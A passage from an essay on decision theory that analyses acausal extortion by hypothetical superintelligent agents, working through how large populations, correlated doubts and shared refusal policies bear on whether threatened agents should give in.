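If w is 10<sup>-30</sup> and there are 10<sup>30</sup> such agents, the chance that at least one is punished is about 63%. With 10<sup>31</sup> agents, it is above 99.99%. With 10<sup>33</sup>, about 1,000 will be punished, almost certainly within 100 of that number. A rule for ignoring improbable outcomes no longer applies, because it is practically certain that some agents who share the policy will be punished.

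This removes one excuse the agents had for ignoring the expected-utility calculation, but it doesn't make obeying more worthwhile. If 10<sup>33</sup> agents each spend a day on X, they lose 10<sup>33</sup> days to save 1,000 of them from punishment. Each punishment must still be as bad as losing 10<sup>30</sup> days before X is worthwhile, just as for a single victim.

The chances also have to be independent. They might be if each victim lives in a different region and only some regions contain aliens. But suppose the 10<sup>-30</sup> is the victim's probability that superintelligent agents punish disobedience at all. Then either every victim is right to fear punishment or none is, and the chance that anyone suffers stays at 10<sup>-30</sup> however many victims there are. Many doubts about acausal extortion are shared by every victim in this way, such as whether a multiverse exists or which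 decision theory threateners use, and a large population doesn't remove them.

The appeal to small probability fails only for an agent that sees the others' choices as linked to its own and also cares what happens to them. A causal agent doesn't regard its choice as affecting the others. A selfish agent may accept that its choice is evidence of what they will do, but still consider only its own risk, which remains 10<sup>-30</sup>.

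Such an agent has a further reason to refuse. One person's refusal can't change a distant threatener's statistics about how often such people give in, but if they all decide alike, their choice determines those statistics. A policy of refusing could then deter every threatener that wants something from them, though not those that punish disobedience for its own sake.
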